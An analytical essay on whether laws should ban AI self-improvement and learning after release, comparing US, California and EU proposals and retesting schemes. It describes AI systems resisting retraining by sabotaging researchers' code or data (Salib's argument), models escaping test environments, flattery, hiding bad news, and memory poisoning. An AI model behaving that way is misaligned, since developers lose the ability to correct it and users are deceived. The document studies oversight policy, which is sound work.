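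Anthropic expects the skills of an AI that can do AI research to carry over to the rest of science. Reed rejects this, and Forethought thinks the transfer would require additional data from each field. Anthropic accepts that some knowledge, such as a drug's effects over decades of use, would still take time to gain.

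## Whether runaway improvement justifies banning learning after release

None of the best-known proposals against self-improving AI explicitly bans learning after release. They are meant to prevent runaway improvement, or the superintelligence it might produce, and often don't make clear whether an assistant that learns from its users would break the rule.

### What the proposals would cover

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, includes the condition that no AIs improve other AIs. This condition applies only to "found systems", which a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, and not to code that people write. Every large language model is a found system. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the plan, discussed the dangers of self-improving systems in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative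 AI*.

Under this condition, whether the bookkeeping assistant may keep learning depends on a technical detail. If engineers write a program that turns the accountant's corrections into weight updates, human-written code is improving the AI, which the condition seems to allow. In self-distillation, the model rereads its own answer alongside the accountant's complaint and supplies the training signal, so an AI is improving an AI, even though the lesson about freight is the same.

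Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would outlaw recursive self-improvement by AI models, as well as models that alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Both bans would last until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. At the end of September 2026, Khanna had released only a summary of the bill and had not introduced it.

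Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI based on what it can do, regardless of how it gained those abilities. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They would ban such systems permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules in place. They don't mention self-improvement or learning after release in their summary. Roll Call covered the proposal on September 23 in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

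Five days later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement itself until research has made it safe (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Brakel was repeating a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and did not define the term.

California has a more specific proposal. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the measure a ban, although a cap could also allow some self-improvement. On December 7, a state senator introduced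 a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

The table applies the published wording to four kinds of improvement.

| Proposal | Saved notes | Updates for one customer | Updates to a shared model | AI research done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
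| Khanna's bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it is recursive |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Only if the result is superintelligent | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, during the pause |
| Future of Life Institute's call | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it is recursive |
| California's recommendations | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if no human takes part |

A better definition would settle only some of these cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI improving its own architecture, training process or code in a way that makes it "meaningfully more capable", and then using the improved version to make further improvements. That would exclude an assistant that only learns where freight belongs, but a regulator would have to decide whether the gains are compounding, which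 researchers have found hard to measure.

Other drafts are worded even more loosely. Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* lists "recursively self-improving AI" as an indicator of "ambition" in an AI, alongside hacking and deception. Loose wording can spread because legislators borrow from one another. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) traces legal definitions of AI as a branching tree.

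### The case for a ban

A ban on learning after release would require a model's weights to stay as they were on the day it was approved. The best argument for such a ban is that people know little about the threshold for a runaway. In the growth model, improvement speeds up when p exceeds 1, and nobody has measured p for a model that learns at work. A developer might push p above 1 with a modest change to its training procedure, and the first round of improvement afterwards would look like ordinary good progress.

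Safety testing could be too slow to help by the time the acceleration is obvious. In the invented runaway, the assistant's error rate halves after 8 months, then after another 4, 2 and 1. If a full safety review takes three months, reviewers who start at the beginning finish before the model has changed much. Reviewers who start at month 12 finish at month 15, when the error rate has halved twice more. Their report describes a model that customers no longer use, and the next review will be further behind.

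Some of the possible harm would also be irreversible. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept the earlier version and controlled the service. It couldn't do the same with a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers. That scenario has become more plausible, since the California recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If a ban turns out to be unnecessary, legislators can repeal it. The importer's assistant will have repeated avoidable mistakes for a few years, but that harm, though real, is recoverable.

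A flat ban would also be easier to enforce than a limit on how fast a model improves. An inspector could calculate a short fingerprint from the file of weights, which changes if even one weight changes, and check in minutes whether the model in use matches the approved one. The inspector wouldn't need to understand how either model works. Enforcing a speed limit would require results from several rounds of training to judge whether improvement is accelerating, and companies could dispute the calculation while the model kept improving.

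In practice the line would be less clear. A model can learn by saving notes, which leaves the fingerprint of its weights unchanged, so a ban on weight updates wouldn't cover what it learned that way. A strict freeze would also stop the developer from training away a dangerous flaw discovered after release. If the law made an exception for repairs, someone would have to decide what counts as a repair. If a company could get a new version approved every week, it could still train on that week's corrections, so the rule would in effect require frequent testing.

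The precautionary argument is still serious, and a low probability of disaster doesn't defeat it. But the same argument applies to every activity that might contribute to a runaway, including AI research in laboratories. Whether it supports this ban depends on how much of the danger comes from learning after release and how much of that danger the ban would remove.

### Whether learning from users is a likely route

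Current evidence suggests that learning from ordinary users is unlikely to cause runaway improvement. Cursor's live training improved programmers' reactions by about 2 to 3%, and in the one experiment that compared equal batches of feedback, the second batch helped about half as much as the first. Once a model runs out of new customers, runaway improvement could continue only if the model learned faster from each correction.

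This evidence has large gaps. Nobody has published a test in which a leading model learns for months from long and varied jobs. Newer models also seem to gain more from practice than older ones did, so a supporter of the ban can fairly say that weak results from small models in 2026 are little guide to a much better learner in 2028. Those results justify a low but nonzero estimate of the danger.

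A few hundred researchers using a model inside an AI company could matter more for runaway improvement than millions of customers. Suppose the model suggests an experiment, a researcher explains why it would be uninformative, and the company trains the model on that exchange. The model becomes better at the work that produces its successor. This is one way for g in the growth equation to become positive, since a model that is better at AI research can improve the procedure by which it learns.

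A law that took effect only when a model reached the public would not cover them. Patel gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic used internally for about four months before releasing it. Representative George Whitesides also warns, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the most advanced systems in AI laboratories are not always the ones the public sees. To close this gap, a ban would have to begin with a model's first use inside the company. It would then apply to much of ordinary AI development, where engineers try a model, notice its faults and train it again.

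### Whether a ban would stop the likelier routes

Automated AI research is the more likely route to runaway improvement, and it doesn't depend on learning after release. A model with fixed weights can write code, run experiments and help design the next model. That was the main way AI contributed to the faster progress METR found at Anthropic. A company could obey the ban by freezing every model at release and still take less time to release each new one.

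The company could also keep most of the benefit of user data by storing a year's corrections and training the next model on them, much as Cursor's data went into Grok 4.5. This would slow the loop, because lessons would reach users once a year instead of every few hours, and it would give testers a fixed model to examine. But each new model would change much more at once, and preventing companies from training on customer records at all would take a far broader law.

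The case for a ban depends heavily on the relative size of the two risks, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, over some period, laboratory research has a 10% chance of causing a disastrous runaway and learning after release has a 0.5% chance, and that the two risks are independent.

| Policy | Laboratory risk | Risk from learning after release | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
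| No new rule | 10% | 0.5% | 10.45% |
| Perfect ban on learning after release | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Same ban, but companies move effort into the laboratory | 10.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Rule that halves the laboratory risk | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

A perfect ban would remove less than a twentieth of the combined risk, and it would make matters slightly worse if it pushed even a little more effort into automated research. If learning after release carried a 5% risk, a perfect ban would instead lower the combined risk from 14.5% to 10%. Supporters who defend the ban on grounds of runaway improvement therefore need evidence that the risk from learning after release is around 5%.

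Critics of *A Narrow Path* made a related objection to its wider condition, which forbids AIs from improving other AIs. One argued soon after publication that this rule would address few dangers that the plan's other conditions did not already cover, and that a strict version would be too unpopular to enact while a weak one would achieve little. The plan's authors replied that restricting the rule to found systems left most software alone. The critic pointed out that it would still apply to nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. Another reader doubted that governments could block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres.

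The first part of this objection is weaker now for laboratories. In 2024 AI did little AI research, but by August 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research. A rule against AIs improving AIs would now apply to the most plausible route to runaway improvement. The objection is much stronger against a ban on learning after release, which would miss that route and affect every customer whose assistant needs correcting.

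Rules can also restrict the public without restricting the laboratory that built the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, highlighted Anthropic's disclosure that it limits how well Claude helps with some requests about developing frontier AI. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objects that if the company with the best model wants progress to slow, it should prevent its own staff from using that model. Otherwise, he argues, the frontier keeps advancing and the company gains more power over everyone else. Howard opposes slowing self-improvement and would rather make it available to as many people as possible. That might spread power more evenly, but it would also give many more groups the chance to start runaway improvement, so it is a poor answer to someone who mainly fears losing control.

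### Whether AI would choose to improve itself

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a different reason to doubt that a runaway will happen. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable predecessor for the same reasons that it threatens people. This gives a capable AI a reason not to improve itself, contrary to the usual argument that it would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand. His argument requires only that the AI acts to achieve its goals, whether or not it feels anything.

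The danger to the predecessor comes from the way training produces goals. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key it could. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

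Salib applies this to an AI that makes paper clips. Its developers rewarded it for making them, but the goal it learned was to bend metal. If it retrains itself to be more productive, the new version may discover that casting paper clips is faster and pursue casting instead. The new version would be better by the developers' standard but a failure by the standard of the old version's goal, so the old version has a reason not to create it.

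Whether an AI acts on that reason depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and ensuring that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib thinks they will come in that order, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to control a new system's goals. An AI at roughly human level would therefore see the risk and hold off on improving itself. He predicts that progress would then level off for a time, at least if the AIs could influence the decision.

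Salib also considers the dangerous case in which an AI learns to preserve its goals before it can improve itself, so nothing would deter it from improving itself once it can. That is likely only if controlling an AI's goals is easier than improving AI. In that case, he argues, people would probably soon learn to control AI's goals too.

Competition might still force reluctant AIs to improve themselves, as it does companies. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than people, because there may be few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. He also suggests that they could hold back human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs to the researchers' programs. An AI that sabotages its own retraining might prevent runaway improvement, but its developer would already have lost control of it.

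The argument's main weakness as a reason for calm is that an AI's preferences need not matter. Cursor's software retrains Composer every few hours because the company wants a better product, regardless of any preferences Composer might have. Salib accepts that people could push AI beyond human level, including by running millions of human-level copies together. They could also use narrow tools that have no awareness of their own goals. The recent acceleration at Anthropic happened while people were directing the work.

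Salib's argument also applies mainly to changes that put an AI's goals at risk. An AI that improves its notes or writes itself better software tools doesn't change its weights, so its goals are at less risk. His argument could be a reason to think an AI is less likely to improve itself against its developer's wishes, but it gives little reason to expect that a company's own training loop will stay slow.

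### Whether a narrower rule would achieve as much

A government could begin by finding out how fast AI systems are improving other AI systems in laboratories. Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems develop other AI systems on their own. Federal evaluators could request companies' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. When they test a model before its release, they would have to measure its ability to do AI research.

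If evaluators collected the same figures every quarter, they could see whether each round of improvement was adding more than the last. Outsiders can't tell this from what companies now choose to publish. But the bill would only gather information, without requiring anyone to slow down when the figures looked alarming. Tests before release also can't detect what a model learns afterwards.

Others want companies to agree on the pace. Senator Scott Wiener of California and legislators in New York and Illinois have called on the leading laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement, verified by outside parties. The sponsors of the monitoring bill cite a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such an agreement would address laboratory research directly,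 but companies could leave it, and the state legislators stress that it would not replace government action.

For models that keep learning, the closest substitute for a ban is to require new tests after a set amount of change. California's recommendations for independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment are a step in this direction. However, it is hard to measure how much a model has changed. Computing power is easy to count, and the European Commission already uses it for a related purpose. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies another firm's general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. But a small amount of training can greatly alter a model's behaviour, so a threshold like this would miss many important updates.

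A better method would be to keep a large, fixed set of test questions and count how many of the model's answers change in substance. The regulator would have to compare each version with the last one that passed a full test. Suppose it instead compared each version only with the one just before, and allowed any update that changed no more than 0.5% of answers. If each update changed a random 0.5%, a hundred updates would affect about 39% of answers, and at one update every five hours, this would take three weeks. If the regulator compared the same updates with the last fully tested version, they would reach a 5% limit after 11 updates, or a little over two days.

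A full test every two days would be expensive, but many safety tests can run automatically. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in 1% of relevant cases, and the regulator wants to know if it has risen to 1.5%. Detecting that rise takes about 7,700 results from each version, by the standard formula for comparing two rates, and a computer can often produce them in hours. Harm that appears only after months of use is much harder to test for. For example, no quick test would show that an assistant has gradually led accountants to stop checking its work. The developer could make small updates between full tests and save larger ones for slower reviews.

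Limits on the size of updates could also rule out a runaway within the loop, whatever the value of p. Suppose a developer may raise a model's measured capability by no more than 5% between tests and must leave at least a month between them. After a year, the most it could gain is

1.05¹² ≈ 1.80

or about 80%. That is fast, but each year's growth has the same ceiling, so the pace can't keep rising. Ord's result about loops with a minimum length works in a similar way. If tests began to fall behind, the regulator could lengthen the interval without having to prove that a runaway had begun.

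This limit would have its own loopholes. A company could improve its model faster within the same 5% if it persuaded the regulator to measure capability on a scale where gains look smaller. The model might also gain a dangerous ability that the chosen tests didn't measure. Most importantly, the limit would have to apply to successors as well as updates, or the company could freeze the old model and release a much more capable one under a new name. A limit that covered both would also restrain improvement in the laboratory, which a ban on learning after release would not.

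The European Union's AI Act shows how a law can permit learning after release and still control it. Its definition of an AI system allows for systems that adapt after deployment. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or judges whether people can repay a loan, must pass an assessment before it goes on the market and another after any substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the original assessment.

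A lender's system might, for example, update its weights each month from records of who repaid, within accuracy limits that its provider set out beforehand. If the provider later let it learn from applicants' private messages, the change would fall outside the plan and could require a new assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs shape what the system learns next. A lender that rejects everyone from one district never finds out which of them would have repaid, so its system can't learn from the mistake.

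These provisions deal with known uses and foreseeable changes, so they don't suit a general model that might learn almost anything. The importer's assistant would probably not count as high-risk. General-purpose models come under separate rules, and the Act's preamble lists models "training other models" among the risks to consider, but the Act sets no limit on how fast a model may improve. A legislature worried about runaway improvement could borrow the idea of declaring changes in advance, but it would have to add such a limit itself.

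A retesting rule of this kind would provide most of a ban's protection against runaway improvement through user data, as long as the tests were good and regulators could stop an update that failed. It would be harder to enforce than a fingerprint check. A regulator that distrusted its tests could reasonably impose a temporary freeze while it developed better ones. The case for a freeze is narrower than the case for a general ban, because it holds only until the tests improve.

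### Changing goals and outdated tests

Some reasons for restricting learning after release do not depend on how fast a model improves. Salib's paper clip example applies even if the new version is no better at making paper clips. Training on new experience can change what a model pursues, and users may reward behaviour that they would reject if they understood it. ChatGPT became more flattering in April 2025 without any leap in ability. A bookkeeping assistant could learn to present accounts the way managers like best, and hide bad news more effectively as it gained experience. Khanna's bill addresses part of this problem by covering models that change their core objectives "on their own", but that phrase might not include an unintended change caused by training on users' reactions.

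Safety tests can also go out of date even when a model improves steadily. If evaluators find in March that a model refuses to help forge invoices, thousands of small corrections may have made it more obliging by June, and the March result would no longer show how it will respond. Saved notes raise the same problem, because an attacker who plants an instruction in an assistant's memory can change its behavior without changing its weights. A rule meant to keep test results valid would therefore have to cover memory, and it is unclear whether most proposals against self-improvement do.

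Checking models that keep learning is harder when every customer has a separate version. If ten thousand firms each had their own added weights, no regulator could examine every set in depth. Regulators could instead test the procedure that produces the weights, by training sample copies on honest, careless and malicious feedback and measuring how much their behaviour changes. The developer could then let ordinary copies learn within limits based on those tests and suspend any that exceed them.
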